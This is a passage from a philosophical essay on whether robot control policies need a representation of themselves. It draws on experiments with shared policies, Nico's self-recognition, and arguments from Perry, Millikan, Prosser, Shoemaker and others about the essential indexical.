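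In the second stage, most teams mix different bodies, and each agent receives descriptions of its own body and its teammates'. Cao and colleagues retrained the policy with less information about the bodies. They also gave the finished policy false information. The success rates below are averages over teams of two, four and eight bodies from the training set.

| Information about bodies | Policy | Success |
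|---|---|---|
| Own and teammates' descriptions | Full | 93.0% |
| Own description only | Retrained | 89.4% |
| An ID for each body | Retrained | 84.0% |
| Neither ID nor description | Retrained | 80.5% |
| Own description with noise as large as the variation in training | Full | 89.6% |
| A teammate's description in place of its own | Full | 71.2% |
| Description of the most dissimilar training body | Full | 66.2% |

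With the descriptions removed or falsified, the policy still had the correct list of the joints each body could move.

An agent that received a teammate's description did worse than one whose policy had learned to work without descriptions, so the finished policy clearly depends on them. Cao and colleagues conclude that the policy needs information about which agent has which capability, not just about the capabilities present in the team.

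That seems right, but the false descriptions differ from the gods' ignorance. Each agent still saw the scene from its own position and moved its own limbs. It had wrong information only about its height and strength, which describe the kind of body it had. The score was even lower with the most dissimilar body, which suggests that the size of the error matters too. To show that mixing up teammates does any special harm, the experiment would need equally inaccurate descriptions from outside the team.

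### Finding an arm by moving it

If nobody supplies a label, a robot can find its own arm in a picture by checking which arm moves when it sends a command. The policy in the previous section used the effects of its commands to infer a body's properties, while here the robot uses them to identify which visible body is its own.

In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) used Nico, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a one-year-old child. Nico's software compared three explanations for the movement of each object in view. The object could be inanimate, in which case it appears to move only occasionally and at random. It could be the robot's own arm, which tends to move when its motors are running. Or it could be another person, whose movements follow the same pattern as the robot's, but the software has to infer when that person is acting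 because it has no access to the commands behind the movements.

The robot Nico watched its own arm for four minutes, with no mirror and no one telling it which object was the arm. Its software started with every probability at 0.5. By the end, it had learned that the arm appeared to move in about 73% of readings when the motors were running and 11% when they weren't, while an inanimate object appeared to move in about 2%.

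Gold and Scassellati then placed a mirror in front of the robot. In 20 repetitions, the software consistently classified the reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement. It classified people as "animate others". The method doesn't use the arm's appearance, so it is promising for telling apart two arms that look identical. Their earlier paper, *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, used the delay between a command and the visible movement for the same purpose.

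On Nico's figures, strong evidence about which of two visible arms is the robot's own could build up in less than a second. Suppose the motors are running, arm A is moving and arm B is still. Under the "self" explanation, the reading of A has a probability of 0.73 and the reading of B 0.27, a ratio of 2.7 to 1 in favour of A. If readings are independent, as the model assumes, seven like these bring the ratio to more than 1,000 to 1. Nico's camera system delivered about nine readings a second.

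But if arm B moves whenever arm A does, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 after each reading. This happens with the two copies at the table, because identical commands make both arms start and stop together. A robot using Nico's method would classify both arms as "self", just as Nico classified its reflection.

Each copy can work out which arm is its own if the copies draw separate random numbers. Suppose each of two copies decides at random whether to move in each of five time slots. There is only a 1 in 32 chance that both choose the same pattern. If the patterns differ, each copy can compare its commands with the shared picture and find the arm that followed them. The random numbers only make the commands differ, and carry no information about which arm is which. During ordinary work, when both arms are moving nearly all the time, the software would have to compare the direction or path of each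 movement. Gold and Scassellati note that their equations allow for this, although Nico's software recorded only whether something moved.

In *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher Paul Teller uses labels and test movements in a thought experiment about robots on a grid. Each robot has a different colour, and mirrors around the grid let every robot see all of them, including itself. A message board shows one instruction at a time, such as an order for the red robot to move to square B5. Each robot has separate modules for seeing, deciding and acting. Two modules belong to the same robot if a wire connects them.

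In one version, the deciding module looks up a colour stored in a register and carries out the instruction if the colours match. In the other version, which has no register, the deciding module has the acting module stamp the robot's feet, and the seeing module identifies the colour of the robot that stamped. A robot can find its own square in the same way and then work out how to reach another robot. If the message on the board is that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag, only the red robot patches its bag. Teller concludes that Perry's supermarket case doesn't by itself show that action requires "I", since these robots use only third-person descriptions. He doesn't claim that people work this way.

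The foot-stamping method works only if one robot moves at a time. Teller says that showing one instruction at a time guarantees this, but every robot that reads an instruction has to stamp its feet to find out whether the instruction is meant for it. If two robots read the board at the same time, both will stamp, and each will see two colours. The robots have to take turns reading the board or stamp in different patterns.

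The two methods also respond differently to a wiring mistake. Suppose an engineer connects the red robot's deciding module to the green robot's acting module. With the register, which still contains "red", the deciding module follows the red robot's instructions using the green robot's body. With foot-stamping, the green robot's feet move, the seeing module reports "green", and the deciding module follows the green robot's instructions. Someone has to update a register, like a prompt, whenever the wiring changes, but a test movement shows which body the module currently drives.

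## Whether information about the body is a belief about oneself

Teller's red robot goes to the right square whether it looks up its colour in a register or stamps its feet and watches. Either way, its deciding module uses information that matches the body it controls. Philosophers disagree over whether such information is a belief about oneself, and over whether an agent needs such a belief to act. Their arguments concern people, gods and imaginary robots, but the mechanisms in real shared policies are good test cases for them.

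Whether a network has beliefs at all is a separate dispute. Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, counts something as having a belief if assuming that it does helps to explain its behavior. This undemanding notion is enough here, because the question is what such a state would be about.

### Rain in Z-land

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry imagines Z-land, whose inhabitants never leave it and never think about other places. When they say "it is raining", no word stands for Z-land, but what they say is true only if it is raining there. Perry suggests that no part of their thoughts has to stand for Z-land either. He calls the place an unarticulated constituent, meaning that it helps make the thought true or false without being represented in it. The Z-landers can leave it out because the place where they see the rain is always the place where they take shelter.

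Perry extends the idea to agents. Someone who sees a cup within reach has information about how far the cup is from her. She doesn't need an idea of herself to use this information, because the eyes that see the cup and the arm that reaches for it belong to one body.

A policy that controls only one arm is in the Z-landers' position. If its wrist camera shows a cup 10 centimetres ahead, it can output a movement of 10 centimetres, and the network doesn't have to represent the arm. A shared policy is harder to classify, because the body changes between deployments but stays fixed within each one.

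Suppose many countries are like Z-land and their inhabitants all learn from the same handbook. If everyone should go indoors when it rains, the handbook doesn't have to mention countries. But suppose that in some countries rain floods the houses, so people there should climb a hill instead. A reader then needs one more fact, which she could put as "it floods". She still doesn't need a name for her country, because she will never apply the handbook to any other.

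Shared policies can work the same way. If arms move different distances in response to the same command, the network needs information about how far its arm moves. It doesn't need to represent a subject that has this property, as long as the property and the picture both come from the arm that will carry out the command. In the best policy with information about the body, *p(a | o, e)*, the variable *e* represents the body's properties, but no variable represents whose properties they are.

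In grammatical terms, a difference in kind between bodies requires a predicate, such as "has seven joints", but the subject "I" in "I have seven joints" can stay unarticulated. This holds even if the body changes during deployment, as when LocoFormer's developers locked a robot's knee, because the new predicate applies to the same robot.

Specifying which robot a property belongs to becomes useful when the input describes several robots. MorphHOI, the policy for humanoids that carry a table together, receives descriptions of its own body and its teammates' bodies. The input has to mark which description is the agent's own, for instance by its position in the list. That mark arguably represents the agent explicitly, because the command now depends on the distinction between the agent and its teammates.

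### Millikan's inner name

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan accepts that an agent who thinks about herself in order to act must do so in a special way, but denies that this way of thinking works like the word "I". An indexical has no constant referent, so its interpreter has to find the referent from the context. Her example is an undated postcard on which Alvin has written, in the first person, that he is off to Rome for a few days. The reader has to know who wrote the card to know who is leaving, which is why Alvin had to sign it. Even when the reader knows that Alvin wrote the card she is holding, she can't tell from this where he is or how to act towards him.

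Millikan calls her inner term for herself "@RM", after her initials. It is special because it stands for a person whom she knows how to move directly. She doesn't have to check who produced the term to know whom it stands for, so it works more like a proper name than like "I". One might object that its reference depends on whose head it is in. Millikan replies that this would matter only to someone who read the thoughts in several heads, and that the language of thought, if there is one, belongs to the thinker.

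The objection applies more directly when networks share weights, because the same pattern of activations can occur in copies that drive different arms, and an engineer inspecting the copies has to ask which arm each pattern concerns. Millikan's reply still works, because the engineer is reading the pattern as a natural sign, as one might read the colour of a chameleon's back to learn what it has been sitting on. This doesn't make the pattern indexical for the network.

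But the reply depends on each copy reading only its own states. If engineers let the copies share a memory, an entry meaning "elbow weak", written by the copy on arm A, can reach the copy on arm B. The second copy can't use the entry properly without information about which arm it came from. The entry is then indexical in Millikan's own sense, and it needs a tag for the same reason that Alvin's card needed a signature.

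An ordinary policy probably doesn't contain anything like @RM. The tag "WidowX" in Qwen-VLA's prompt is tied to abilities, because it affects how the network moves an arm, but it applies to every WidowX and so doesn't single out any one of them.

Millikan suggests in her revised paper that this lack may not matter much. She now suspects that people don't routinely represent themselves in their intentions either. Her model is the honeybee's dance, which shows other bees the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. Changing the dance changes the direction it shows, but no change would make it show the direction relative to the moon. The dance therefore has no part that stands for the sun or the hive. She thinks vision similarly shows where things are relative to the perceiver without any part that stands for the perceiver.

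Her question, what could vary in the sign, is useful to ask of a body description. Changing the link-length entry makes the description fit a different kind of arm, but changing entries can't make it describe the identical arm at the next table instead. On this view, the description represents a kind of body and is only connected to an individual one.

### Acting without "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires any first-person representation. In their example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation is that he has beliefs such as "I am about to be shot" and "If I duck under the table, I will not be shot". On their account, he ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that ducking will save François.

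The difficulty is that a bystander, Anais, can have the same beliefs and the same desire and yet run for help. Cappelen and Dever answer with the Action Inventory Model, in which an agent has many intentions, including some about what other people do, but only a limited inventory of actions. If an intention matches an action in the inventory, the agent acts. Otherwise, the intention produces no action. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's.

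They offer the model as one way action could work, without claiming that people work like this. They also explain how to construct others. Take any theory that requires a first-person belief, remove the belief, and have a helpful god do what the belief did. The god sees that François believes François is in danger and sends him under the table, whether or not he believes "I am François". In a version without the god, assistants monitor an absent-minded executive's brain and bring him a beer when he wants one, so he doesn't have to keep track of where he or the beer is.

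In robotics, these assistants are software. Cloak's converter adapts commands meant for a Franka to another arm, so the network doesn't need information about which arm it controls. The 14-number design for the two arms and the lidded box is close to a working Action Inventory Model, because each arm's software uses its own seven numbers and leaves the other seven unused.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ninan points out that two people can do the same thing, since François and Anais can both duck. If the action is simply ducking, both can do it, and the model doesn't explain why only François does. A robot policy with seven outputs has the same problem. "Lift" is available to both arms, so something besides the shared plan has to determine which of them lifts. That could be a camera angle or a label rather than a first-person belief.

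Torre objects that an agent must also believe that she herself can take the action. If Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know that she has it, she presumably won't use it. The 14-output network has no belief that it can take an action, but the two arms still do their separate jobs. Torre could reply that the network causes movements without acting. The disagreement would then be about what to call an action, which an experiment on robots won't resolve.

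Bermúdez argues that an explanation is incomplete if someone could have every belief and desire it mentions and still not act. François, for example, could fail to duck because he believes he isn't François. Magidor notes that two people with all the same beliefs can also act differently because of physical limits. Similarly, a robot with an unplugged motor won't move even if its network outputs the right command. So even if someone could have a set of beliefs and desires and not move, that doesn't show that they lack a belief about themselves.

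I think Cappelen and Dever's recipe is best read as moving information about the body to another part of the system. When Cloak is running, the information that fits a command to a body is still there, in the converter's geometric model and the arm's address. Cappelen and Dever are arguing against the claim that action *always* requires first-person beliefs. One possible case without such beliefs would refute that claim, but it wouldn't show that the whole system could do without information about the body.

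### Prosser's regress

Prosser agrees with Cappelen and Dever that indexicals as such aren't essential and that no special kind of content is needed. He thinks the important thing is how an agent represents relations between itself and its surroundings.

Prosser imagines a creature that lives on a line and eats objects by extending its tongue when they are exactly one metre away. An onlooker who wanted to react at the same moment would normally have to detect both the creature's location and the object's. The creature needs only the distance between them, which it could get from the time an echo takes to return. Prosser calls its representation of that distance first-person redundant, because also representing the creature would add nothing the creature needs. He considers this the nearest equivalent in experience to Perry's unarticulated constituent.

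The same shortcut works for strength and weight. Someone who lifts a box can feel that it is heavy for her without comparing its weight with her strength, though she would have to compare its weight with another person's strength to judge whether it was heavy for them. Similarly, the policy in Rapid Motor Adaptation uses eight numbers to adjust the robot's gait, and these don't list its load and motor strength separately.

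Prosser's regress argument is meant to show that action requires a representation of this sort. Suppose Smith wants to pick up a cup, and all he has is the information that the cup is to Smith's left, in a form that anyone could have. Jones could have the same information, and to make Smith take the cup, Jones would have to do something to Smith, such as push his arm. Smith is no better off than Jones, so he too needs to know how he is related to Smith. If that information also comes in a form that anyone could have, he needs a further relation, and so on. If *R(S, o)* represents a relation between Smith and the cup in the public form, the series runs

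$$R_1(S, o),\quad R_2(S, S),\quad R_3(S, S),\ \ldots$$

and it stops only when some relation has the form *R({S}, ·)*, where the braces mean that *S* is first-person redundant. Prosser concludes that at least one such representation is necessary for the ordinary actions people perform. He adds that the argument would still hold if the representation were below the level of conscious thought, so it doesn't depend on the network being conscious.

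A wrist camera can supply the first-person redundant representation that Prosser asks for. "The cup is 10 centimetres ahead" gives a single distance, with no separate entry for the gripper's position. A ceiling camera gives the positions of the cup and the gripper, and the network has to combine them into a movement, say 10 centimetres north. Prosser could count that movement as the first-person redundant representation. Millikan, or Cappelen and Dever, could answer that the regress ends at the cable to the motors, which doesn't represent anything.

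Prosser argues against stopping at the cable. Even someone who moved objects by willpower alone would have to will one thing to move object A and another to move object B. If the wrong object moved, he would have been mistaken about how he was related to that object, and Prosser holds that "the possibility of error implies representation."

That inference seems too quick for wiring. If an electrician connects a doorbell to the wrong flat, pressing the button rings the neighbour's bell, but the button hasn't misrepresented anything. A network whose output goes to the wrong arm may not have misrepresented anything either. The case is different if training has adapted the weights to one arm. A network trained on an arm with a reversed motor outputs −1 where a normal arm needs +1. If engineers connect it to a normal arm, the arm moves away from the cup, and saying that the network misrepresents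 how commands relate to movement helps explain why.

Prosser's conclusion is also weaker than the phrase "essential indexical" suggests. It requires an agent to represent how its surroundings relate to it, but the agent need not represent itself. A simple policy with a wrist camera may meet that requirement, though nothing in it corresponds to "I".

### When a robot would need "I"

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock ask what engineers would have to build into a robot that reasons about the world roughly as people do. They conclude that the robot would need a mental "I", which they call a non-descriptive designator because it refers without a description. They compare it to the pointer on a GPS map, which marks a place by its position on the map.

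The need comes partly from the robot's goals. A robot that works in a setting its designers know well could pick itself out as "the first type 17 robot constructed", and its goals could concern whatever fits that description. But if it located everything it saw relative to that object, and then discovered that nothing fitted the description, it would lose its grounds for all its judgments about where things are. Ismael and Pollock call such a design "brittle". Designers of a robot that has to work in unpredictable settings can't choose a description that is sure to always fit.

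Reasoning about abilities also requires beliefs about oneself. A robot that acquires new skills has to learn what it can do from times when it tried something and it worked. Ismael and Pollock argue that it must therefore be able to register that *it* was trying, rather than that the movement just happened.

Shared policies do face unpredictable bodies, and fixed descriptions of those bodies do fail, as with the Go2 with a restricted leg. But the remedy there was a better description that still contained no "I". The policy also kept controlling the same Go2 when the description was false, because the description had never determined which robot moved. Ismael and Pollock similarly say that the built-in description in their example "isn't really functioning descriptively" if the design automatically applies it to the agent's own body.

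Most robot policies also lack the goals that drive Ismael and Pollock's argument. "Put the cup on the plate" doesn't mention the robot, and a policy that follows this instruction is more like the chess computer they discuss, which can reason about the board with little use for such designators. But if all the robots share a list of battery levels, a policy given the instruction "if your battery is low, let another robot finish" has to connect "your" with the right entry. A serial number in the prompt would do this until someone installed the policy on another robot without updating the prompt.

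Ismael and Pollock give an example of a robot that could make the connection without a serial number. Its cameras are fixed in the corners of a room, its electronics are on the ceiling, and it controls robot hands on electric carts. The cameras show the whole room from outside, so the images don't mark any hand as the robot's own. But if the robot can sense how its hands are moving, it can look for hands in the images that move the same way and conclude that it controls them. It can then learn that backing those hands up to a wall socket relieves its "hunger". They think it can do all this without assigning itself a location.

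As their paper's title suggests, they also make a more radical claim. They argue that the mental "I" in such a robot would refer to nothing, though it doesn't need to refer to anything to do its job in reasoning. On this view, the robot would falsely believe "I exist". One can set this claim aside and still accept the point about design, that the "I" is there because of the job it does.

### What makes a token a token for oneself

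According to functional accounts, a state is *de se* because of the information that feeds it and the actions it starts. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, illustrates this with Elwood, a soldier with amnesia. When a nurse brings food, Elwood knows whose hunger he feels and whose mouth to put the food in, although he doesn't know his name. Feeling hunger is a normally self-informative way of learning something, and bringing food to one's mouth is a normally self-effecting action. Perry calls the knowledge that connects them primitive self-knowledge and attributes it to animals as simple as snails. He compares this collected information to a file folder and doesn't require an idea of a self to hold it together.

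LocoFormer's memory plausibly does something similar. It accumulates one robot's readings and commands, and it guides that robot's next movements.

Perry's soldier has another kind of self-knowledge before his injury, because he knows his name. If he reads on a bulletin board that Elwood Fritchey has kitchen duty, he can combine that with the hunger he feels. An experimenter could test for something comparable in a robot policy by putting its serial number in the prompt and later adding the message "robot 17 has a weak elbow". A policy that can attach such information to itself should change its commands only if its number is 17. None of the experiments described so far tested this.

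In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis work through the functional idea with an imaginary robot, JP-B4, that is leaking oil. Under its rules, leaking robots need repair, and robots that need repair must get to the repair shop. Suppose the procedure is to find the robot, grab it and tow it. If JP-B4 then acquires the belief "I am leaking oil", it searches for something called "I" and reports that it can't find it.

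Now suppose the procedure has an extra line: if the robot's name is "JP-B4", drive to the shop. The belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" then makes the robot drive to the shop, even though the belief contains no "I". Anderson and Perlis conclude that a token, whatever its form, leads to action because it is connected to the parts of the system that produce action.

They also explain why a robot would need such a token. It has to respond differently to a leak in itself than to a leak in another robot. In a more extreme case, rescue robots share all their perceptions. JP-B4 is in the path of a train and has to run, while KQ-C5 has to keep still because of a tiger. If the robots mix up their beliefs, JP-B4 may stay on the track and KQ-C5 may run from the tiger. Each perception therefore needs a tag identifying the robot that had it, like the entries in the shared memory.

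Unlike most body labels, the name in JP-B4's belief determines which robot is acted on. If that name changes to "KQ-C5", JP-B4 goes and tows KQ-C5. If the name in Qwen-VLA's prompt changes from one arm to another, the network still controls the same arm and at most moves it in a way that would suit the other. MorphHOI's agents also kept moving their own limbs when given a teammate's description, but less successfully. In Qwen-VLA and MorphHOI, the label or description works as a predicate, because changing it can affect how the robot moves but not which robot moves.

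Lynne Rudder Baker sets a higher standard in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981). She argues that an agent must be able to form intentions, which requires an irreducible first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as oneself without relying on a name or description. Machines lack this perspective, she says, so they can't act. If she is right, a policy that clears a table doesn't act, even if its commands suit the arm well.

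The main reply, a functionalist one, is that if a first-person perspective consists in having states with the right sources and effects, then JP-B4 is a sketch of how to start building one, and the claim that machines lack it needs further argument. Cappelen and Dever would reject an earlier step, because they deny that intentions have to be first-personal.

Baker could answer that JP-B4 has a rule attached to a name and no conception of itself. That may well be true, and it may be true of current robot policies too. But a snail presumably has no conception of itself either, and it still seems to do things. In later work, Baker distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants have, from a robust one that requires a self-concept. Her argument is more convincing about actions that require a self-concept, such as making a promise, than about picking up a cup.

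### Robot A's camera, robot B's motors

Suppose two identical arms, A and B, stand at separate tables, and a technician connects A's camera to the network that drives B. A cup stands 10 centimetres in front of A's gripper, and a glass jug stands 5 centimetres in front of B's. The network outputs "forward 10 centimetres", and B knocks over the jug.

If the network mistook A for itself, it made what Shoemaker, in *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness* (1968), calls an error through misidentification. Such an error occurs when someone knows that a particular thing has some property but wrongly takes that thing to be another. For example, if Smith sees a man with a torn coat in a mirror and wrongly takes the man to be himself, he may conclude "my coat is torn". He is right that someone's coat is torn but wrong about whose. By contrast, if Smith feels pain, he can't be right that someone is in pain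 and wrong only about who it is. Shoemaker calls judgments like "I am in pain" immune to error through misidentification.

The network hasn't misidentified anything in this sense, because its state includes no identification that could be mistaken. That state could be expressed as "cup 10 centimetres ahead", and the network didn't derive it from "the cup is 10 centimetres ahead of that arm" and "that arm is mine".

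Shoemaker recognises that some judgments are immune only in the right circumstances. "I am facing a table" is normally immune when someone bases it on seeing a table in front of her, but not when she sees herself and the table in a mirror. Similarly, the technician has removed the circumstances that the network's state depends on. Perry imagines a scientist who crosses the nerves from two people's stomachs, so that the more one eats, the fuller the other feels. He therefore says only that feeling full is *normally* a way of finding out about oneself.

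Perry's earlier idea of an unarticulated constituent helps locate the fault. When the wiring is correct, the picture and the command concern the same arm, so the network doesn't need to represent which arm it is. Here the picture concerns A but the command moves B, so no single arm can be the unarticulated constituent. The network's internal state may still be exactly what it would be if A's camera and motors were connected correctly, so "misconnection" seems a better word for the fault than "misidentification".

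Real misidentification requires more structure. Suppose a ceiling camera shows both arms, and the network first locates each gripper and then selects one as the gripper it controls. It could locate the left gripper correctly but wrongly select it as its own. Perry's shopper made the reverse mistake when he saw himself in the mirror and took himself for someone else.

To detect the crossed camera, the network needs evidence that its commands aren't producing the movements shown in its camera images. A policy like RT-X doesn't receive its past commands as input, so it has no direct record that it commanded an arm to move.

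With such a record, the evidence could build up quickly. While the robot Nico's motors were running, its own arm appeared still in about 27% of readings and an inanimate object in about 98%. Each reading of a still arm therefore favours "my commands aren't moving this" by about 3.6 to 1. If the readings are independent, four of them favour it by about 170 to 1.

But a jammed motor would also leave the arm still. If the network receives B's joint readings, they show B's joints turning while the picture shows no movement, which makes a jam unlikely. A frozen camera image could still explain the mismatch. If another network then starts to move arm A, the picture will change in ways that don't follow the first network's commands, which rules out a frozen image. If the technician had crossed the joint sensors as well as the camera, the network would receive no information from B at all.

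A network that adapts to its body could make the situation worse. If training included arms with weak motors but never a crossed camera, the network might treat the still picture as a sign of a very weak motor and send larger commands, making B swing harder each time. This kind of self-identification estimates the body's properties but assumes that the sensors and motors belong to the same body.

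To detect the crossing, the network has to treat "the arm I see is the arm I move" as something that might be false, so it must represent the arm in the picture separately from the arm that receives its commands. Gold and Scassellati's software does something close to this when it compares "self" and "other" as explanations for its visual input. Representing another property of the arm instead would not help, since A and B share all the relevant properties. This is among the strongest cases discussed here for something like the thought "that arm is mine", although the network could also represent it as "this output moves that arm".

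The networks cannot detect some crossings. Suppose the technician swaps both cameras, so that each network receives images of the arm that the other one drives. If the two scenes match exactly and the networks start in the same state with the same random numbers, both send the same commands. Each network's images then show an arm moving as that network commanded, and both arms lift their cups. The networks get evidence of the swap only if the scenes or the arms' movements differ.

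### Represented or only connected

The table applies each theory to mechanisms that these works mostly don't discuss. Each cell gives what the theory would plausibly count as represented. Any other link between the network and the robot is only a connection. "Finding its own arm" means picking it out from several arms in view.

| Mechanism | Perry (1986) and Millikan | Cappelen and Dever | Prosser | Ismael and Pollock | Anderson and Perlis |
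|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Nothing | Nothing; it limits which actions are available | Nothing by itself, unless the network can be wrong about it | Nothing; it helps settle what an "I" would mark | Nothing; it lets a token start actions |
| Input cue | Kind of body, or where things are, with no subject | Facts that need no "I" | With a wrist camera, distances from which the robot drops out | Where things are relative to "here" | Facts about the body, with no self-token needed |
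| Body label or description | Kind of body, with no subject | Kind of body, in the third person | Kind of body, in a form others could use | A body that fits a description, which may become false | Kind of body, unless the label selects which robot to act on |
| Self-identification | How the body responds, with no subject | How the body responds, in the third person | What the robot can do, with the robot dropping out | Abilities, which need "I" when the robot reasons about them | How the body responds; a self-token only if records of other robots are mixed in |
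| Finding its own arm | The robot, in contrast with others | "This output moves the left arm" | The arm's position, then a movement from which the robot drops out | "I control the left arm" | A token for the robot, tied to its motors |

The theories differ least over wiring. One could use Prosser's remark that error implies representation to argue that even a cable involves a representation, but the doorbell example suggests that it doesn't.

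It is harder to tell from a robot's behaviour whether it stores "this output moves the left arm" or "I control the left arm". If engineers connect the network to the right arm, either sentence becomes false, and a test movement can correct either one. The "I" in Ismael and Pollock's version would be more useful if it also appeared in the robot's goals, its memories and its reasoning about what it can do, but a policy that only moves cups has little use for it there.
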